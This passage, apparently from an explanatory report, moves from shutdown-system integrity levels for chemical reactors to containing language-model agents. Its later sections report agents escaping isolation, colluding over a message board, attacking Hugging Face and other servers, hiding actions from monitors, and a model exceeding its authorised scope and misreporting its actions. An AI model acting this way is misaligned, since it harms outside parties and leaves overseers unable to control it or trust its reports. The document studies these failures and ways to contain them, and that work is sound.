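*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still relies on these two experiments for its case on commercial cooling, and distinguishes them from a broad, durable rollout. It doesn't count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning (learning from the results of one's own actions) without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to Google's. The label matters little for safety, because both systems predict the results of many actions and choose among them.

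### A separate shutdown

A similar controller could regulate the cooling of a reactor in which a chemical reaction produces heat. If the reactor gets too hot, the reaction can run away and burst the vessel. IEC 61511 is the standard for shutdown functions in such plants, and Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, names it as good practice. In this reactor, the shutdown function would consist of a temperature sensor, a logic unit and a valve that stops the feed.

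The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), an unchanged copy of the 2003 edition that IEC replaced in 2016, describes protection as a series of layers. The layers include the control system, alarms that prompt operators to act, the shutdown system, relief valves and emergency plans. An ordinary control system can be credited with reducing risk only by a factor of less than 10, partly because it may itself start the accident. Older guidance from HSE is stricter and treats a control failure as part of what starts an accident rather than as a failure of protection. A learned controller's internal limits, however elaborate, would therefore count for little or no risk reduction.

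Stopping the feed may not be enough, because the material already in the vessel keeps reacting. HSE mentions injecting an inhibitor or providing emergency cooling. These measures need power, water or compressed gas when the danger arises, so those supplies are also part of the shutdown function.

### One upset in ten years or one a year

The shutdown acts only when something else has gone wrong, which engineers call a *demand*. Its *probability of failure on demand* is the share of demands on which it doesn't work. If every failed demand leads to an accident, then

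accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

Suppose society tolerates 5 accidents in 10,000 years of operation. The conventional controller causes one dangerous upset every ten years, and the learned one causes one every year.

| | Conventional controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous upsets per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Tolerable accidents per year | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
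| Permitted failures on demand | 5 in 1,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Required risk reduction | 200 | 2,000 |
| Safety integrity level | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |

SIL 2 covers risk reduction factors from 100 to 1,000, and SIL 3 from 1,000 to 10,000. In this example, the shutdown needs SIL 3 if upsets occur more than once every two years. If the operator installs the learned controller and leaves the shutdown unchanged, the expected accident rate rises from one in 2,000 years to one in 200. The controller is outside the safety function (Level C in TR 5469), but it changes how much risk reduction the safety function must provide. IEC 61511 therefore requires the specification to state the assumed sources of demand and their rate.

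Moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 takes substantial work. If a hidden fault disables the shutdown once in 100 years on average and engineers test it once a year, each fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average. The shutdown is therefore unavailable 0.5% of the time, or 5 parts in 1,000. To reduce that to 5 in 10,000 by testing alone, engineers would have to test it about every five weeks. SIL 3 also requires programmable logic to tolerate one more hardware fault than SIL 2 does.

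If upsets occur more than once a year, the 2003 text normally limits failures per hour instead. The tolerable rate of 5 accidents in 10,000 years is 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which again requires SIL 3. The number of upsets then no longer affects the requirement, because an upset soon follows any hidden failure of the shutdown. Even a very poor controller therefore can't raise the requirement above SIL 3, provided that a working shutdown can handle every upset the controller causes.

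One upset in ten years is close to the best rate an operator may claim for an ordinary controller. HSE accepts no claimed rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 11 years, and expects operators to support their claims with operating experience, reliability analysis or industry data. By the rule of three, showing that rate by testing alone would take 34 failure-free years at one plant. The developers of the cooling controller in Luo and colleagues' trials retrained it daily, so no version could build up such a record. HSE advises anyone using a learning system for direct process control to treat it as novel and assess its risks, which seems right. Until there is better evidence, a cautious designer would assume frequent upsets and specify SIL 3 from the start.

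### When a river is also at risk

The 2003 text defines harm as injury to people, including injury that results from damage to property or the environment. Read literally, this excludes a toxic release that kills the fish in a river but injures no one. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the part of the standard that explains how to choose a safety integrity level, covers protection of the environment as well as of workers and the public. It also allows companies to use the method to protect their assets, but classes this as a non-safety application. The loss of a server hall would then not be a safety matter, although ISO/IEC's 2022 definition of safety includes property.

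IEC (2016) has separate *risk graphs* for environmental damage and asset loss, and also covers failures that cause more than one type of loss. A risk graph is a diagram for finding the required level from the consequences and likelihood of a failure. Separate scales make sense because a scale for injuries can allow for the hours when nobody is near the reactor, but the river is exposed at all times. The severity of environmental damage depends on how far it spreads, what it affects and how long recovery takes.

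*Environmental Risk Assessment*, by Waite, Johns and colleagues, explains that British operators of major-hazard sites must assess possible major accidents to the environment and reduce the risks to as low as reasonably practicable. The authorities accept the method in *Environmental Risk Tolerability for COMAH Establishments*, a guideline from CDOIF, a forum of industry, trade unions and regulators.

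The environmental limit can be the stricter one. Suppose the reactor accident would also poison the river for decades, and the tolerable rate for such pollution is 5 in 100,000 per year. The shutdown then needs SIL 3 even with the conventional controller, and SIL 4 with the learned one. Under IEC 61511, designers should avoid SIL 4 where reasonably practicable and consider a safer process or additional layers of protection. The cheapest solution might be a wall around the reactor to keep a spill out of the river, or keeping the conventional controller.

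### Shared sensors

Multiplying the upset rate by the probability of failure on demand is valid only if the shutdown is no more likely to fail during an upset than at other times. This condition is not met if the controller and the shutdown share a sensor. If the reactor's temperature sensor starts to read too low, the controller reduces the cooling and the reactor heats up, but the shutdown receives the same low reading and does not act. If this happens once in 50 years, it alone causes 40 times the tolerable number of accidents, whatever the integrity level of the logic unit and the valve.

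The 2003 text forbids using a safety device for ordinary control if its failure would also create a demand on the safety function, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. This analysis should be hard to pass for a learned controller, which may come to exploit errors in the shared sensor.

Luo and colleagues saw this happen in a building where a sensor in the main supply pipe determined whether the water met the 45°F limit. That sensor read 2°F lower than the chiller's own sensor, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which made the main sensor read 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a correction for poor calibration. That is true if the main sensor was accurate, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which sensor was wrong. If the main sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was above the limit.

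Small temperature errors matter more in the reactor than in an office building, where slightly warm water hardly matters. If an optimiser relies on the shutdown system's sensor to stay within its temperature limit, and that sensor reads 5 degrees low, the optimiser would let the reactor run 5 degrees too hot. Using separate sensors for control and shutdown avoids this, and HSE recommends comparing the protective system's measurement with the control system's. The comparison works best if the sensors use different technologies, since two identical ones can clog or drift in the same way.

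Independence also has to cover software access. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes designs that range from physically separate control and shutdown systems, often from different suppliers, to a single logic unit that runs both. It observes that engineers change control systems far more often than shutdown systems. Daily retraining would make that difference extreme, so a learned controller should be allowed to read data from the shutdown system but never write to it.

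### Running close to the limit

An optimiser tends to run a plant near its limits, because doing so often saves energy or raw materials. Suppose the shutdown acts at 180°C and the vessel is in danger at 200°C. Under the conventional controller, the temperature averages 160°C with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If the optimiser raises the average to 170°C and the standard deviation stays the same, the shutdown point is two standard deviations away instead of four. If temperatures are normally distributed, the vessel would spend about 700 times as long above 180°C. This factor is only a rough guide, because real upsets often come from faults rather than ordinary fluctuations. If the optimiser also halved the standard deviation, the shutdown point would again be four standard deviations away, and ordinary fluctuations would trigger the shutdown no more often than before.

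The margin between 180 and 200°C gives the shutdown time to work. A higher average temperature doesn't in itself shorten that time, but a faster temperature rise does. If the shutdown needs 60 seconds to stop the reaction and the temperature rises by 0.2 degrees a second, the reactor reaches 192°C. At 0.4 degrees a second, it reaches 204°C even though the shutdown works as designed. An optimiser could cause the faster rise by running fewer pumps, which saves energy but leaves less spare cooling when one fails. The higher integrity level wouldn't help, because it makes the shutdown more reliable but doesn't make it faster.

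The operator should therefore limit more than the temperature. The conventional control system could enforce a minimum reserve of cooling and a maximum amount of unreacted material, regardless of the optimiser's output. Gamble and Gao's narrow operating range follows the same idea, although they planned to widen it as the technology matured. In a hazardous plant, the operator would need to re-estimate how often upsets occur and how fast they develop each time the range was widened.

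Operators can check the first of these estimates in service by counting how often the shutdown has to act. If the true rate were one upset in ten years, the chance of two in the first year would be about one in 200. An operator who sees two that soon should conclude that the assumed rate was probably wrong and return to the conventional controller until the shutdown meets the stricter requirement.

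## Language-model agents, whose conditions of use are hard to define

Engineers know which disturbances to look for in a reactor, so a plant operator can count how often its shutdown system has to act. They know much less about what to look for in a *language-model agent*, which combines a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) with tools for searching files, running programs or sending messages. People instruct the agent in ordinary language, and the same agent may draft a letter and change a pump's settings.

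ISO/IEC's definition of safety depends on defined conditions and dangerous states, and both are hard to list for an agent. Hawkins's conditions for a stop-sign detector gave 1,728 combinations, whereas a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different 100-word instructions, though most would be nonsense. The dangerous states depend on what the agent's tools are connected to. Deleting a file from a folder of drafts is harmless, but it may endanger patients if the file contains a hospital's drug doses.

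Repeating a test may also give a different result. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, notes that developers usually build randomness into a language model's output. Unlike the stop-sign detector, an agent may follow the same instruction correctly nine times and fail on the tenth, so testers have to repeat each test and estimate how often the agent succeeds.

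### An operational design domain for an agent

Suppose a waterworks uses an agent to diagnose faults and propose how much chlorine to add. Its operational design domain (ODD) could look like this:

| Condition | Permitted | What ordinary software can enforce | What depends on the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read sensor records, draft work orders, propose a chlorine dose | Block all other tools | Whether it uses a permitted tool for the intended purpose |
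| Data | Records and manuals of this plant | Block all other files | Whether it treats a sentence in a manual as information or as an order |
| Users | Engineers on duty | Check the login | Whether it accepts a pasted note that claims the manager's approval |
| Duration | One hour and 200 actions | Stop the agent at the limit | Nothing |
| Authorised scope | "Find out why pump 3 is vibrating" | Block work orders for other pumps | Whether the task includes ordering a new pump |

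Software can enforce the limits in the third column whatever the model outputs, but a series of permitted actions can still be dangerous. For example, closing one of two parallel valves may leave the town with water, but closing both cuts it off. With 20 possible actions and 30 steps, there are about 10³⁹ sequences, far too many to test. Engineers can instead forbid the dangerous state directly, such as by blocking each valve from closing while the other is closed, but only if they know that state in advance and can measure it.

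*Authorised scope*, meaning what the user has permitted the agent to do for a given task, is the hardest condition to enforce. An instruction rarely lists everything it excludes, and a model can fail to retain the instruction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways OpenAI's tests had not captured, so the company paused internal access to it. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs. It trained them to retain instructions better and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. The user can then let the work continue, so the safeguard also depends on the user's judgement.

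### Isolation that did not hold

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was a research model for internal use only, and the tests ran with fewer safeguards than the company's products. Safety therefore depended largely on isolating the agents. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research covered the main days of the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

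| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The agents can't reach the internet | Agents in training first reached it on 26 May, and agents under test reached it on 8 July, after a repair |
| The agents can't communicate with each other | About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| The agents can complete their tasks | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible |

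About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some private test data ended up in a public collection. Agents also gained control of part of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

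In ISO/IEC terms, most of this harm concerns security rather than safety. It would also have concerned safety if a compromised server had controlled the chlorine at a waterworks.

The unsolved tasks seem to have acted as a triggering condition. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. The agents had no useful way to report that a task was impossible, whereas the software for diabetic eye disease can return "insufficient quality". OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

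The agents' own judgement did not reliably limit their actions. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they had recognised it was outside their task. OpenAI described a case in which one agent stopped over such a concern, but continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part. At the waterworks, approval should therefore reach the control software through a channel that no agent can write to.

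METR's counts of agents and messages are more certain than its explanation of why the agents attacked. It concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, which they analysed largely with AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, an agent had successfully disguised a command, though only on a small scale.

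OpenAI can fairly object that customers don't use its models under these test conditions. When it later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's instructions and control software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. But the risk also depends on the number of runs. If the rate fell from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, there would still be a 95% chance that a model would compromise infrastructure at least once in 30,000 runs.

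People also missed chances to intervene. A team at OpenAI had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company failed to act on. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert.

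### A model withheld for exceeding its scope

In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also communicated poorly about the work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions.

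False accounts make the other failures more dangerous, because a supervisor who relies on the agent's summary can't correct an action that the summary omits. The waterworks would need a record of every tool the agent used, kept by software that the agent can't alter.

Jain also described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. A model that gives up easily is less useful, but one that keeps trying may exceed what the user permitted. A release requirement could set separate limits for the two. If the limit for exceeding scope were one session in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 representative sessions without a violation, by the rule of three. They would also have to agree on what each instruction permitted, which is easier for "read this file" than for "fix the problem".

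Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was a reasonable use of a safety requirement, although the model had improved in some respects and users had to wait for those improvements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still cites the model as one held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### Fifteen minutes to notice, hours to stop

Another research model reached the internet during training on 20 September. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to Mint, OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after the alert.

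In August, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert belonged in that category, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. For comparison, the agents on the July message board posted an average of about 1,400 messages and files every two and a half hours.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its research models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't have to build its own stop, much like the independent shutdown in a process plant. But it can't recall a message the agent has already sent, and a program the agent started on somebody else's server could keep running.

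The remaining delay is mostly the time people take to decide whether to give the command. OpenAI has proposed an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. This would not have helped in September, when somebody responded within three minutes. It would be safer to pause automatically unless a person establishes that the alert is false. Unlike an aircraft or a two-legged robot, a training run can usually stop without endangering anybody.

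OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had by then used its knowledge of the incident to improve it. The September alert is better evidence, since nobody knew in advance what the model would do.

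The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October without internet access. By then OpenAI had begun a wider review, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had corrected the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this.

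### Safety cases before training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

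The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what the documentation should cover. Developers would check the training tasks for errors and penalise models that exploit them. They would attack their own containment before relying on it, monitor the agents live and store unalterable transcripts. The graders that reward a model for good results would not see its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working on a task, because rewarding that text could teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitors.

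A safety case for training has to cover a system that changes while the case is in force. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the July model. Evidence from the first week of a run may therefore not apply in the fourth. The safety case would have to set limits on such behaviour in advance, and developers would have to stop the run if the model exceeded any of them.

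Evidence about containment also becomes outdated. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to look for ways out of the new offline environment. The models found some, and according to The Straits Times, OpenAI closed them before training resumed. Even if these models find no more, a more capable successor might.

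*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". Training in a closed environment is a much narrower context than release as an agent with access to a user's files. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could satisfy them and still lack an argument that the model is safe to release. In November, OpenAI described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it reaches customers.

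The choice of reviewers raises the same concern as with car manufacturers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto over a training run. This is better than requiring only one person's approval, but they all work for the company, which loses money when training stops. An outside reviewer with access to the evidence and a veto would be a stronger check.

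According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman later proposed that companies, not just OpenAI, demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models cross an agreed capability threshold. They would base the threshold partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower values are better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

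Perplexity may help decide which models need close attention, but it can't replace an operational design domain (ODD), because the same model is more dangerous with access to chlorine pumps than without it. OpenAI's chief scientist also acknowledges that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

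### Keeping the model out, or building limits around it

The voluntary guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 concerns *operational technology*, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and that a language model can fabricate a plausible but false answer.

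The agencies' guidance accepts some uses of AI in plants. The agencies expect predictive models to work close to the equipment, for example to detect early signs of a fault. They expect language models to work mainly in business networks, with data exported from the plant. They recommend limiting AI's active control without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend that operators set thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI.

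Reliability figures support keeping language models out of safety functions. By the rule of three, demonstrating even SIL 1 would take 300,000 failure-free hours. A popular agent could accumulate those hours quickly, but hours spent drafting letters don't show how reliably it would dose chlorine. If the developer replaces the model every three months, about 140 waterworks would have to run the same version continuously for those three months to reach 300,000 relevant hours.

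The alternative is to enclose the model in a *bounded wrapper*, which is conventional software or hardware that limits what the model's output can do. At the waterworks, the wrapper might accept only doses between 0.5 and 1 milligram per litre and changes of at most 0.1 milligram an hour. Engineers could verify these limits without understanding the model. The wrapper could also hand control to a simple program when a measurement approaches a dangerous value, as the simplex architecture does in aircraft.

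This fits the agencies' advice, because the wrapper makes the safety decision and the model only proposes a dose. But the limits have to suit the circumstances. After heavy rain, the water may need more than 0.5 milligrams, so a permitted dose could leave germs alive. The wrapper therefore needs its own measurement of water quality and a rule for raising the minimum.

A wrapper is much harder to specify for an agent with general access to computers, because no gauge can show whether the agent is attacking someone else's server. OpenAI's monitoring uses other models to review an agent's reasoning and actions, so a learned component again makes part of the safety decision. The reviewing model may miss the same problems as the agent. The wrapper also has to withstand an agent that searches it for weaknesses. In July, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the environment that was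 supposed to isolate them, even though OpenAI had tested it.

The Indian Express reports that Nvidia has offered an open-source platform with controls meant to keep agents inside their permitted environment. Such products may make ordinary use safer, but for a safety function, a small wrapper that can pass on only one number within fixed limits is easier to defend than a large platform with many services, each of which may contain a flaw.

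Language models should therefore not be used in safety functions for now. For other tasks, a wrapper that limits what they can do can make them acceptable if engineers can measure the danger. A cautious waterworks would send the agent a copy of its sensor data over a one-way link and have an engineer enter any dose change the agent proposes. The engineer would first need to check the proposal against an independent measurement, since the agent's explanation could be fabricated too.
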